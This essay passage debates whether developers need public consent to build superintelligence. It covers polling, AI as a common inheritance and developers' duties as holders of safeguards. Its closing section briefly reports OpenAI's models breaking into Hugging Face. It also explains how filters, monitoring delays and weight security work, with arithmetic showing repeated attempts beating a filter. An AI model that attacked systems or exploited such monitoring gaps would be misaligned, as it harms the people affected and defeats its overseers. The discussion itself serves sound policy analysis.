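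Governments often do things that affect people's safety without asking each person. For example, they change traffic rules knowing that this will alter who dies on the roads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need for full informed consent grows with risk, impact and controversy over values, and is greater when the practitioner is poorly supervised or has a conflict of interest. Building superintelligence rates high on all of these factors, so the need for consent is unusually strong, even though consent is unusually hard to get.

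### Would people agree if they were well informed?

One substitute for actual consent is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were, for example, rational and well informed. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* tests this and other models of consent on proposals to alter the climate deliberately. Like advanced AI, geoengineering could affect everyone, and nobody could opt out of some forms of it.

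Doctors rely on something similar when they treat an unconscious patient who would presumably have agreed. But they do so because the patient can't answer, whereas most of the people AI developers put at risk can.

Wong also discusses a well-known objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing, because if the reasons for a project would convince any rational person, those reasons are enough to justify it. So developers could present Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy to the public as an argument, but the calculation doesn't show that the public has accepted that argument. Even well-informed people may disagree, since one may long to live for 1,400 years while another may think that such a life would no longer be a human one.

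The philosophers Philip Kitcher and James Fishkin have suggested that some policies on scientific questions should follow the decision that an informed public would make. Arnon Keren replies that such imagined decisions may be useful evidence about which policy is best but have no authority. This seems right, because people who lose a real vote have at least taken part in it, which they haven't done when someone else guesses their opinion.

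### Why users can't consent for everyone else

People consent to an act under a particular description, so the fact that more than a billion people use AI does not show that they approve of what its developers are building. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a spreadsheet has agreed to let it process the spreadsheet, but not to let the developer use their subscription fee to train a successor that might escape control.

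Many users don't approve of where AI is going, either. In an August 2026 survey of Americans, reported in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48 percent of daily AI users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents. Some people also use AI because their employer expects them to.

Even a user who knowingly accepted the risk of extinction could accept it only for themselves, just as a patient can't consent to a neighbour's operation. A billion users are about an eighth of the world's population, and everyone else faces the same risk.

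A developer might reply that non-users consent by not objecting. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people who live in a country tacitly consent to its government. David Hume answered that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who objects to advanced AI can cancel a subscription or never take one out, but that barely changes the danger to them.

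Another version of this argument infers consent from the risks people already accept. If they are willing to drive, perhaps they have implicitly accepted other technologies that are equally dangerous. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure for comparing very different risks and assumes that people apply the same values everywhere. It also lets experts decide what everyone else has agreed to. For AI, the comparison is also difficult because nobody knows the probability of harm.

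### Votes and elected governments

Häggström thinks that medical consent doesn't scale up, but that developers still need democratic consent. Even leaving extinction aside, he argues that the companies will disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society if they succeed, and he considers it an injustice to do this without asking. Genuine consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw neither. By the autumn of 2026, data centres had become a prominent issue in American election campaigns, but this hardly gave voters a say on whether to build superintelligence.

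Häggström asks for a solid majority of humanity, but if 60 percent agreed, about 3.2 billion people would still not have consented. A majority has no general right to gamble with a minority's lives, and a vote would not make it acceptable to play Russian roulette on one unwilling person. The case for majority rule is better when the voters share the risk, because they then have a strong reason to take it seriously. It is also better in ordinary elections, because the people who lose can win the next one.

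That second safeguard disappears if the decision is irreversible. A patient can withdraw from a trial, but nobody could withdraw from a superintelligence that had escaped control. Voters could reasonably permit one more stage of development if they kept the power to stop afterwards. That would be much closer to medical consent than a single vote on whether to launch.

A world majority could also be concentrated in a few countries. The seven most populous contain slightly more than half of humanity, so in principle a proposal could pass without any supporters elsewhere. Switzerland deals with a smaller version of this problem by requiring constitutional amendments to win a majority of voters and a majority of cantons.

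Varelius suggests that where vetoes are inappropriate, each person's power over a decision should depend on what they have at stake. This sensibly gives a shareholder's profits less weight than a stranger's life, but it is harder to apply when everyone's life is at stake. In the earlier example of a launch that would give survivors 20 more years, a young person could lose 50 years and an old person eight. The young person would get about six times as many votes as the old one if votes were based on possible losses, but the same number if they were based on possible gains. Giving everyone one vote is cruder, but people are more likely to accept it.

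Elected governments could decide on their citizens' behalf. Wong discusses a proposal by David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer under which geoengineering is legitimate if legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected approve it and respect people's moral rights. Democracies handle most dangerous technologies in a similar way. But no institution represents everyone advanced AI could affect, and a legislature's failure to act is not approval. Bills that require approval before release would at least force governments to decide.

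Wong warns that people who insist on everyone's explicit consent often assume a participatory view of democracy, which others may reasonably reject. Someone who prefers representative democracy may be satisfied if people accept the institutions that decide. The warning is fair, but it does little to help developers, because neither view allows a company's board to decide for the public.

### Could developers pay for consent?

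A developer could offer people money to accept the risk. If a death counts as a loss of ten million dollars, compensating one person for a 1 percent risk of death would take 100,000 dollars. Paying that to eight billion people would cost 800 trillion dollars, about seven times the world's annual output. Poor people would probably accept much less, so a developer could cut the bill by paying them less for the same risk, but the exchange would then look more like exploitation than consent.

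Paying people who have refused may give them less to complain about, but it doesn't turn their refusal into consent. A burglar who leaves cash for a television has still taken it without the owner's consent.

### People who have no vote

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Fallout reached people on nearby islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. American voters had elected the government that ordered the test, but the islanders and the fishermen had no say in it. An American vote in favour of superintelligence would likewise give no say to people elsewhere who would be affected, and there would be far more of them.

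Other countries have not agreed to let the United States or China make this decision for them. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas. Across them, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27 percent trusted China and 53 percent trusted the European Union, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In another survey, 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and the share in Indonesia was 76 percent.

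Voters in the leading countries may also have different interests from people elsewhere. In a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 43 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, and 51 percent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. A national vote can give a government authority over its companies, including the power to stop them from endangering foreigners, but voters can't consent to that danger on the foreigners' behalf.

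About three in ten people alive are under 18. Parents consent to operations for their children, but doctors and courts can overrule a parent who chooses badly, because parents are supposed to act for the child's good. A parent who voted for a launch would likewise have to ask whether it was a good gamble for a child with 70 years ahead, even if it was an excellent one for a grandparent.

Future people can't consent to anything. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) argues that the debate about whether they would consent to inherited genetic changes is confused, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict such changes. The same applies to AI, because developers who needed the consent of people not yet born could never act, and neither could anyone who wanted to build a dam or have a child. It makes more sense to ask what living people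 owe to those who come later. A parliament could appoint someone to represent their interests, much as a guardian represents an orphan, without claiming that they had consented.

### What the public has said so far

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*). The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as different as Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center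 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures.

The Statement requires "strong public buy-in" without specifying which public, how large a majority, or who would measure it. Both of its conditions must be met, so public approval would not be enough while scientists still disagreed about whether superintelligence was safe. The signatories are therefore asking for control of the risk as well as public consent to it.

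The institute released a poll with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes online interviews with 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The pollsters first gave people short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI". According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said "never". Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible".

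Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that developers had not asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that the institute had. The institute polled only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of humanity. It also campaigns on the issue, so its poll is more convincing alongside polls by organisations that don't.

Several of these appeared in 2026, and they point the same way:

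- The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adult citizens between February 17 and March 20. Sixty-five percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults published on September 30, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Offered four options on pace, 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down.
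- Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll of American adults published on October 8. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

Much less is known about opinion in poorer countries. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Vietnam, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). The worry is therefore not confined to rich countries, but people can worry about a technology and still want it.

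These polls are not a vote on superintelligence. People who say that AI is developing "too fast" may be thinking about jobs, and they might answer differently if the question gave a probability of extinction and promised a cure for cancer. A question about rivalry with China might also change the answer, since slightly under half of AP-NORC respondents considered competing with China highly important.

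Developers could also argue that most respondents know little about AI. In medicine, a poorly informed patient's refusal usually stands, even though the same ignorance can undermine consent. The comparison is imperfect because a patient who refuses an operation mainly affects their own body, while a public that refused superintelligence would also be refusing for those who wanted it. Still, the developers are the ones who need permission. American surveys suggest that most people would accept slower development with independent testing, and very few respondents have endorsed a race.

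### When any developer can decide alone

Asking other people before acting also makes mistakes less likely. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when several people or groups can each take a step that affects everyone. Suppose a step is dangerous, and each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent, even though each is careful and 90 percent reliable. With ten developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be 65 percent.

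The developer most likely to take the step is the one that has most underestimated the danger. Requiring agreement changes the odds considerably. The table also shows how often each rule would block a safe step if each developer had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous.

| Who must judge the step safe | Dangerous step goes ahead | Safe step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
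| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and his co-authors argue that people in this position should often defer to the group, for example by discussing the evidence first or acting only if most of the others would. They also recognise the opposite problem, in which any one member can block something useful. Giving all eight billion people a veto would be an extreme case. Today's situation is closer to the top row of the table, since any developer acting within the law can go ahead on its own judgement.

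These figures are correct only if the companies make mistakes independently. But developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers, so they may well make the same mistakes. If their judgements always matched, the chance of a dangerous step would be 10 percent under all three rules, and polling all five companies would be no better than asking one. Outside experts and the public would then be more useful, because they are less likely to share the companies' blind spots and have less to gain from going ahead.

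National approval doesn't fully solve the problem either. If five governments can each license a developer, the same arithmetic applies to them, and a cautious country would still be exposed to the decision of the most optimistic one.

### Has anyone ever voted on a technology?

Defenders of AI developers can point out that nobody held a referendum on the steam engine, electricity or the internet. If those technologies were legitimate without a vote, it seems unfair to demand one for AI.

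Some countries have voted on major technologies. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 percent against opening a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. These votes were about particular uses, and neither country consulted its neighbours, but they show that voters can decide such questions before a technology is in general use.

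Most older technologies also spread slowly enough for people to respond. Legislatures regulated factories and cars as injuries mounted, and countries could learn from each other's successes and failures. This gave people a rough, gradual form of consent, though it worked badly for some. Oil companies sold leaded petrol from the 1920s without asking the people who would breathe the fumes, and it damaged children's brains for decades, so the lack of a vote in that case is a poor reason to develop dangerous AI capabilities without one.

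The objection is strongest as a warning that voters might reject beneficial technologies. People often fear a new technology before they have seen its benefits, and a world that had needed a majority vote for every invention would probably be poorer and sicker. That is a good reason not to hold a referendum on each new chatbot, but a weaker reason not to hold one on a system that might kill the voters. After the referendum on the Zwentendorf plant, its supporters campaigned for years to reverse the result. They could do so because a no vote, even if mistaken, left everyone free to reconsider. Still, some of the people whom superintelligence might have saved would die before the next vote.

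## Does it matter that AI is built from what everyone has made?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons. The text includes recipes, court judgments, computer code, scientific papers and arguments between strangers, and very little of it came from anyone who worked for an AI company. The novelist Robin Sloan (2025), in *Is it okay?*, treats it as part of "humanity's common inheritance". If he is right, the public may have a claim on developers. The argument has four steps:

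1. Models get most of their value from writing, code and science that billions of people produced over many generations.
2. No company created most of that material, and no company could replace it.
3. A company that builds something valuable mainly from other people's work does not own the result outright, but holds it partly in trust for them.
4. People for whom a company holds something in trust are entitled to a share of the benefits and a say in the risks.

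Much of the writing on this subject considers only whether people have a claim to a share of AI's benefits. It is harder to show that they should also have a say over dangerous capabilities because AI is built from what everyone has made.

### How much of a model's value comes from other people?

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn 3.85 dollars an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a 70,000-word novel would cost 150 dollars and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* about 86,000 dollars, although its fifteenth edition actually cost 32 million. Even so, the text would have cost at least ten times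 as much as the training for every model, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4.

These figures measure how much work the developers got for free, not how much they owe. Rebuilding a medieval cathedral would cost a fortune, but a photographer who sells postcards of it doesn't owe that sum to the masons' descendants. The people who wrote the text also had their own reasons for writing it, and they still have the text.

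Sloan thinks human writing accounts for close to 90 percent of a model's value, but would concede half. Any such percentage is doubtful. The text, chips and software produce a useful model only in combination, so dividing the value among them is like dividing a rectangle's area between its length and width.

The first step is therefore safer as the weaker claim that developers could not have built AI without the inheritance. Sloan defends this claim well. Companies now pay for new training material and generate more with AI, but he points out that only a model already trained on ordinary human writing can use this material, and that such a model often produced it. Sloan says his question would be moot if a company commissioned a whole internet's worth of new text. But even then, the hired writers would be using languages, mathematics and stories they had not invented.

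### Contributors, heirs and owners

In the simplest version of the argument, developers owe something to the people whose work is in the training data. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) asks readers whether AI owes them for their small part in creating it. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, someone who has posted 200,000 words online would be owed about $430. This version identifies who did the work and how the company used it, but it gives the most to people who post the most and nothing to the more than two billion people who don't use the internet. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) also note in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that one person who threatened to withhold their data would have almost no bargaining power, because a few pages make no real difference to a model.

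A broader version treats everyone alive as an heir to past knowledge, whether or not they have written anything. Alperovitz and Daly (2008), in *Unjust Deserts*, argue that up to 90 percent of current economic output comes from this inheritance. A modern farmer grows far more than a medieval farmer who worked just as hard, because the modern farmer has a tractor that someone else invented. According to Dollars & Sense's *Unjust Deserts by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly*, the book draws on David Ricardo's idea that some income comes from outside forces rather than the recipient's effort, and on John Stuart Mill's view that such income should belong to society. Alperovitz and Daly add that people depend more on inherited knowledge as a society advances, so any one person can rightfully claim less of the society's wealth.

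*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Patents and copyrights expire, after which the work belongs to the public, and libraries make it available to people who could not buy it. By analogy, models trained on public knowledge should also be available to people who cannot pay.

In the most ambitious version of this argument, humanity as a whole is the owner. *Advocating for Public Ownership of Future AGI* argues that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, should be publicly owned because it would be the culmination of collective human knowledge. International law already has a comparable idea. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses the same phrase for the minerals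 of the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Under the Convention, no state may claim those minerals, and an International Seabed Authority acts on humanity's behalf, but a company that mines them with the Authority's permission owns what it brings up.

It matters which version is right, because a contributor might sell their claim and an heir could demand a share, but an owner can refuse permission altogether. Ownership by humanity would be the most useful version to people worried about dangerous AI, but it is the hardest to establish. The seabed became common heritage because states signed a treaty, and no treaty does the same for human knowledge. Seabed minerals also existed before anyone did any work, whereas a model exists only because a company built it. Even treaties have had limited success. Fewer than 20 states have joined the Moon Agreement, and none of them is the United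 States, Russia or China. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention either, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

Catholic social teaching offers a position between private and collective ownership. John Paul II's encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981) describes every worker as inheriting both the resources of nature and what other people have already made from them, especially technology. John Paul accepted private property, but held that it is subordinate to everyone's right to use the goods of the earth. On this view, a developer may own its models, provided that it uses them in a way that also serves other people.

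### Enough and as good

John Locke gave the classic account of how anyone can come to own part of what everyone shares. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he argued that God gave the earth to humankind in common, but that a person who gathers acorns or ploughs a field comes to own them by mixing labour with them, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Philosophers call this condition Locke's proviso.

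Nozick doubted that mixing labour with something makes it one's own. He asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the sea's owner or merely waste his juice. *Some General Remarks on Private Property* (2026) cites a similar objection by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thought the idea of mixing one's labour was confused and couldn't be quantified. The objection weakens both sides' claims in the dispute about AI. A blogger whose posts went into a training set of trillions of words is in much the same position as Nozick with his juice, and a company can't claim to own the common stock of knowledge just because it has added some clever engineering.

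The proviso seems to favour developers because knowledge is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. After a company trains a model on Wikipedia, all of Wikipedia is still available, whereas fencing off a pasture keeps out other people's sheep.

AI can still harm the people and websites that produce knowledge. Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that users who get answers from a model stop visiting the sites the answers came from, which then lose advertising revenue and contributors. Customers may also use an image generator instead of hiring the artists whose pictures trained it. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) compares this to the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when wealthy landowners turned shared fields into private property and many villagers lost their livelihoods. He argues that AI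 companies turn a commons into private wealth, and that large amounts of low-quality AI text weaken the communities that maintain it. The comparison is fair for a programmers' forum that has lost its volunteers, but less so for Shakespeare or calculus, which need much less upkeep.

Nozick kept a version of the proviso, under which nobody may take something out of common use if this leaves others worse off than before. A person may not take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like, but a medical researcher who makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals may refuse to sell it, since nobody had the drug before. A developer whose model finds a cure resembles the researcher, but would resemble the waterhole's owner if the developer's work had made clean text as scarce as water in a desert.

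### Does benefiting from the past create a debt?

Nozick accepted that everyone benefits from language and institutions made by "a long string of long-forgotten people", but denied that this creates "a general floating debt which the current society can collect". He thought that someone who throws books into a stranger's house can't then demand payment for them.

Unlike the stranger in that example, who had books thrown at them, AI developers sent out programs to copy as much of the web as they could. Many site owners now use a file called robots.txt to tell these programs to keep out, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that companies routinely ignore it. A developer that copies a site after its owner has refused can hardly say that it merely received a gift. Nozick's point is much stronger when an author released their work for anyone to use or died three centuries ago.

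The philosopher Elaine Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory Of Distributive Justice*, objects that Alperovitz and Daly massively undervalue individual intellectual work and are confused about causality and gifts. She has a point, since millions of people inherited the same mathematics and the same internet, and very few of them built a frontier model. But several companies reached similar abilities within months of each other, which suggests that no single company's contribution was essential. A developer that defends itself by saying a rival would have built the same system anyway also weakens its claim to have created the value.

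A broader difficulty is that every invention draws on the past. Bakers use inherited knowledge of yeast and ovens, and nobody thinks they hold their bread in trust for humanity. Alperovitz and Daly would accept part of this comparison, because their argument is about wealth in general. A developer could therefore reply that it owes what any successful business owes, and pays it in taxes.

Sloan thinks AI is different because the ordinary rules for borrowing assume that someone uses part of the commons, while language models use all or nearly all of it. The difference is one of degree, but it is very large. Taxes also go mainly to the governments of a few rich countries, while the inheritance came from everywhere. Arabic mathematicians helped develop algebra, but their descendants in Cairo get nothing from a tax paid in California. The heirs therefore have a reasonable case for sharing the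 gains more widely, even if nobody can calculate their exact share.

### What American courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In a case that three authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that training language models on their books was fair use, an exception to copyright that permits some copying without the owner's consent. His *Order on Fair Use* (2025) compares training to human learning: "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts." Alsup thought it would be unthinkable to make people pay each time they recalled a book or drew on it in their own writing. He also allowed Anthropic to scan millions of printed books it had bought, but held that it had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies.

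Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but on narrower grounds. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) reports that Chhabria wrote that the plaintiffs might well have won if they had presented evidence that AI-written books would flood the market for theirs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* notes that he also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for text would harm the public interest. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

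Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The payment per book is 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's estimate for writing a novel. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals. The settlement compensates authors and publishers for pirated copies, but neither it nor Alsup's ruling requires payment for training itself.

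These decisions weaken the contributors' legal claim, but they hardly affect the heirs' moral one. Copyright protects particular works for a limited time, and it never covered ideas, languages or the writings of people long dead. Williams argues more generally that something lawful may still be unjust. Sloan rejects the comparison with a human reader because no reader could answer a million people at once. He is right that scale can change what is acceptable. A village can let one family fish its pond with a rod and still forbid a trawler, because the trawler would empty the pond. A critic of training still has to say what its larger scale takes from other people.

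### From a share of the benefits to a say over the dangers

If everyone does have a share in the inheritance, it could look like Alaska's oil dividend. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend gives residents no power to stop an oil well. They have some control over drilling because they vote in state elections, and they would keep that control if the dividend ended.

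The windfall clause works in a similar way. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. Suppose a company agreed to give away a fifth of any yearly profit above a threshold of 1 percent of world output (roughly $1.1 trillion). If it made $2 trillion in a year, it would give away about $180 billion, or some $22 for each person on earth. Because the commitment is voluntary and costs nothing unless the company becomes immensely rich, companies might agree to it fairly easily. But the clause would not give the recipients any control over what the company builds.

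The right to a say over dangers seems to come mainly from being exposed to them, so people can have a say even if they have no share in what creates the danger. Suppose a potter digs clay from the village common and leaves plenty for everyone else. If the potter's kiln might burn down the village, the neighbours may demand that the potter make it safe, and they could demand the same if the potter had bought the clay elsewhere. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that the public should help determine acceptable risks, and it likewise gives this right to everyone AI affects. It treats training on public data as a further reason for transparency and accountability.

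Trusteeship might connect the inheritance to the danger more directly. A trustee manages property for other people and must be loyal to them, keep accounts and act prudently. A trustee who staked a family's whole fund on a bet with a 90 percent chance of multiplying it tenfold would breach their duty, even though the expected return is excellent. This standard is much stricter than Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy. If developers are trustees for humanity, they must not risk everything just because the average outcome is favourable.

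Even so, trusteeship gives people a right to careful management rather than a right to decide. Beneficiaries can demand information and sue a reckless trustee, but they usually can't give the trustee orders. Under an English rule from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), they can end a trust early if all of them are adults of sound mind and all agree. Humanity as a whole could never meet that condition, because many people are children and others will not be born for centuries.

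Developers are also probably not suitable trustees. Nobody appointed them, and trustees normally may not profit from their position without permission, whereas developers have investors who expect a return. Anyone who takes the idea seriously should probably want an independent trustee. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes licences for sharing creative work, says in its statement *Sharing in the Age of AI* that the power to decide must rest with the communities that create and maintain the knowledge. Chan and colleagues propose a national public trust, which would collect text from the web and license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The trust could also require audits and limits on access to the models.

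Such a trust would give the public a say because it would control something developers need. For example, it could refuse to license text to a company that failed a safety test. Chan and colleagues had misinformation and unemployment mainly in mind, but a trust could use the same power to address other problems. It would have worked better before developers copied most of the web. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that text written by models could make human text less important to developers, which would weaken the trust's position. A trust in the United States or Britain would also answer to that country's legislature, so the farmer in Malawi would again have no vote.

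The Law of the Sea Convention comes closest to combining a share of the benefits with a say over the activity. It provides for humanity to share the benefits of seabed mining, and it allows the council of the International Seabed Authority to suspend operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment and to close areas where there is substantial evidence of a risk of such harm. The states that negotiated the Convention had to write these powers into it separately, because declaring the minerals a common heritage was a reason to create an authority but did not settle what the authority could forbid.

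Developers often justify the risk of dangerous capabilities by pointing to the cures and wealth that everyone will receive. But if part of those benefits already belongs to the public because AI is built from what everyone has made, a developer can't use that part to justify putting people in danger, since it would only be giving them what they were already owed. A developer might answer that the cures wouldn't exist unless it built the system. That supports its claim to credit for its own contribution, but not for the whole benefit, because it admits that it supplied only part of what produced the cures.

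### Giving the inheritance back

Releasing a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, seems the most direct way to give something back to the people whose work it was built from. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) reports that many developers present openness as their way of returning value to the communities whose data they use, but that the models often remain closed to outside scrutiny and the communities often get too little credit. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes who benefits from it. For example, a free model is of little use to someone without a computer that can run it.

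Open weights can still be a real benefit. In July, Hugging Face's staff relied on an open model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's systems after commercial models blocked their requests. But criminals can download the same files, and nobody can recall them. An executor who finds dynamite in an estate would fail the heirs by leaving it where anyone could take it, even though it belongs to all of them.

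Chan and colleagues distinguish between letting everyone use AI and letting people decide together how it is used. The two can conflict, because once everyone has a powerful model, it may be much harder to restrict any particular use. People who want a say over the dangers therefore have a reason to oppose giving everyone the most dangerous systems, even if that would be the most generous way to share the benefits.

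Developers can give something back more safely by sharing revenue, offering cheap access to models they still control, or publishing discoveries made with the models. For example, a company could release the formula of a new antibiotic without releasing the model used to find it. The public would get the drug, but the company would still decide which diseases to use the model on next.

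## What do developers owe as holders of the last safeguards?

While a developer keeps a model on its own computers, it controls several protections that nobody else can operate without its cooperation:

- It can secure the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking skills that it released in September 2026.
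- It can limit access, for example by offering some abilities only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.
- It can filter misuse, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate programs that block them.
- It can monitor what users and the model itself are doing, and stop them.
- It can delay a model or never release it.

These protections depend on each other. Suppose 1,000 people want help with building a weapon, and a filter stops 99 percent of attempts. If each person tries once, about ten succeed. If each tries 100 times and the attempts are independent, about 630 succeed, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is roughly 63 percent. If the developer notices the attempts and closes each person's account after five attempts, only about 49 succeed.

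Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, and it can be slow. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in that hour. By November, OpenAI was training models offline and could halt a research model within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Those 35 seconds don't include the time it takes a person or an automatic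 check to notice that something is wrong.

Few companies hold safeguards of this kind, and each holds them only for its own models. Neither regulators nor the people Astra might harm can filter requests to it from outside OpenAI. Some safeguards also can't be restored. A developer can switch a filter back on in minutes, but better security won't recover weights that a thief has already copied.

These safeguards are closer to being the last ones for some dangers than for others. Companies can protect themselves from many cyberattacks by updating their software. Most people would have to wait for a vaccine against a new pathogen. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be nothing anyone outside the developer could do.

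### From control to duty

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that special duties, such as a doctor's duties to patients, come from vulnerability rather than from agreements, as people often assume. In his view, if one person's interests depend heavily on what another does, the second has a special responsibility to protect those interests, and the responsibility grows with the power to affect them. He thinks even promises bind mainly because other people come to rely on them. He also argues that when vulnerable people depend on a group, its members must organise themselves to protect them.

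On this account, a developer's duty to strangers doesn't need a contract. But if vulnerability alone were enough to create a duty, there would be too many duties. The owner of a village bakery is vulnerable to anyone who opens a better one next door, but fair competition doesn't wrong the owner. A surgeon who alone could perform a certain operation would have to work every waking hour.

Most people think the duty to rescue depends on how much the rescuer must sacrifice. In the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 example, a passer-by must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if this ruins the passer-by's clothes. Few people think the passer-by must give up a career to save a stranger. A developer could therefore argue that encrypting files is a small sacrifice, like ruining one's clothes, but that giving up a fifth of its monitored computing power, or shelving a product worth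 billions of dollars, is more than anyone may demand of a rescuer.

A developer, however, owes more than a passer-by because it created the danger. In 1980 James Miller, who was squatting in a house in Birmingham, fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. In *R v Miller* (1983) the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but because he had created the danger, he had a duty to do what he reasonably could about it. A neighbour who saw the smoke and did nothing would have behaved badly, but would not have been guilty of arson. People who create a hazard must sacrifice more to contain it than bystanders must, and it would be odd for them to complain that safety makes their project less profitable.

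A developer that gives up a safeguard must justify that decision to the people it leaves exposed, because giving up control is itself a use of control. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter or monitor how people use the model. It can't claim that this ends its duty, any more than a lifeguard can end the duty to watch swimmers by leaving the beach. Otherwise, a duty that depends on control could reward developers for giving it up.

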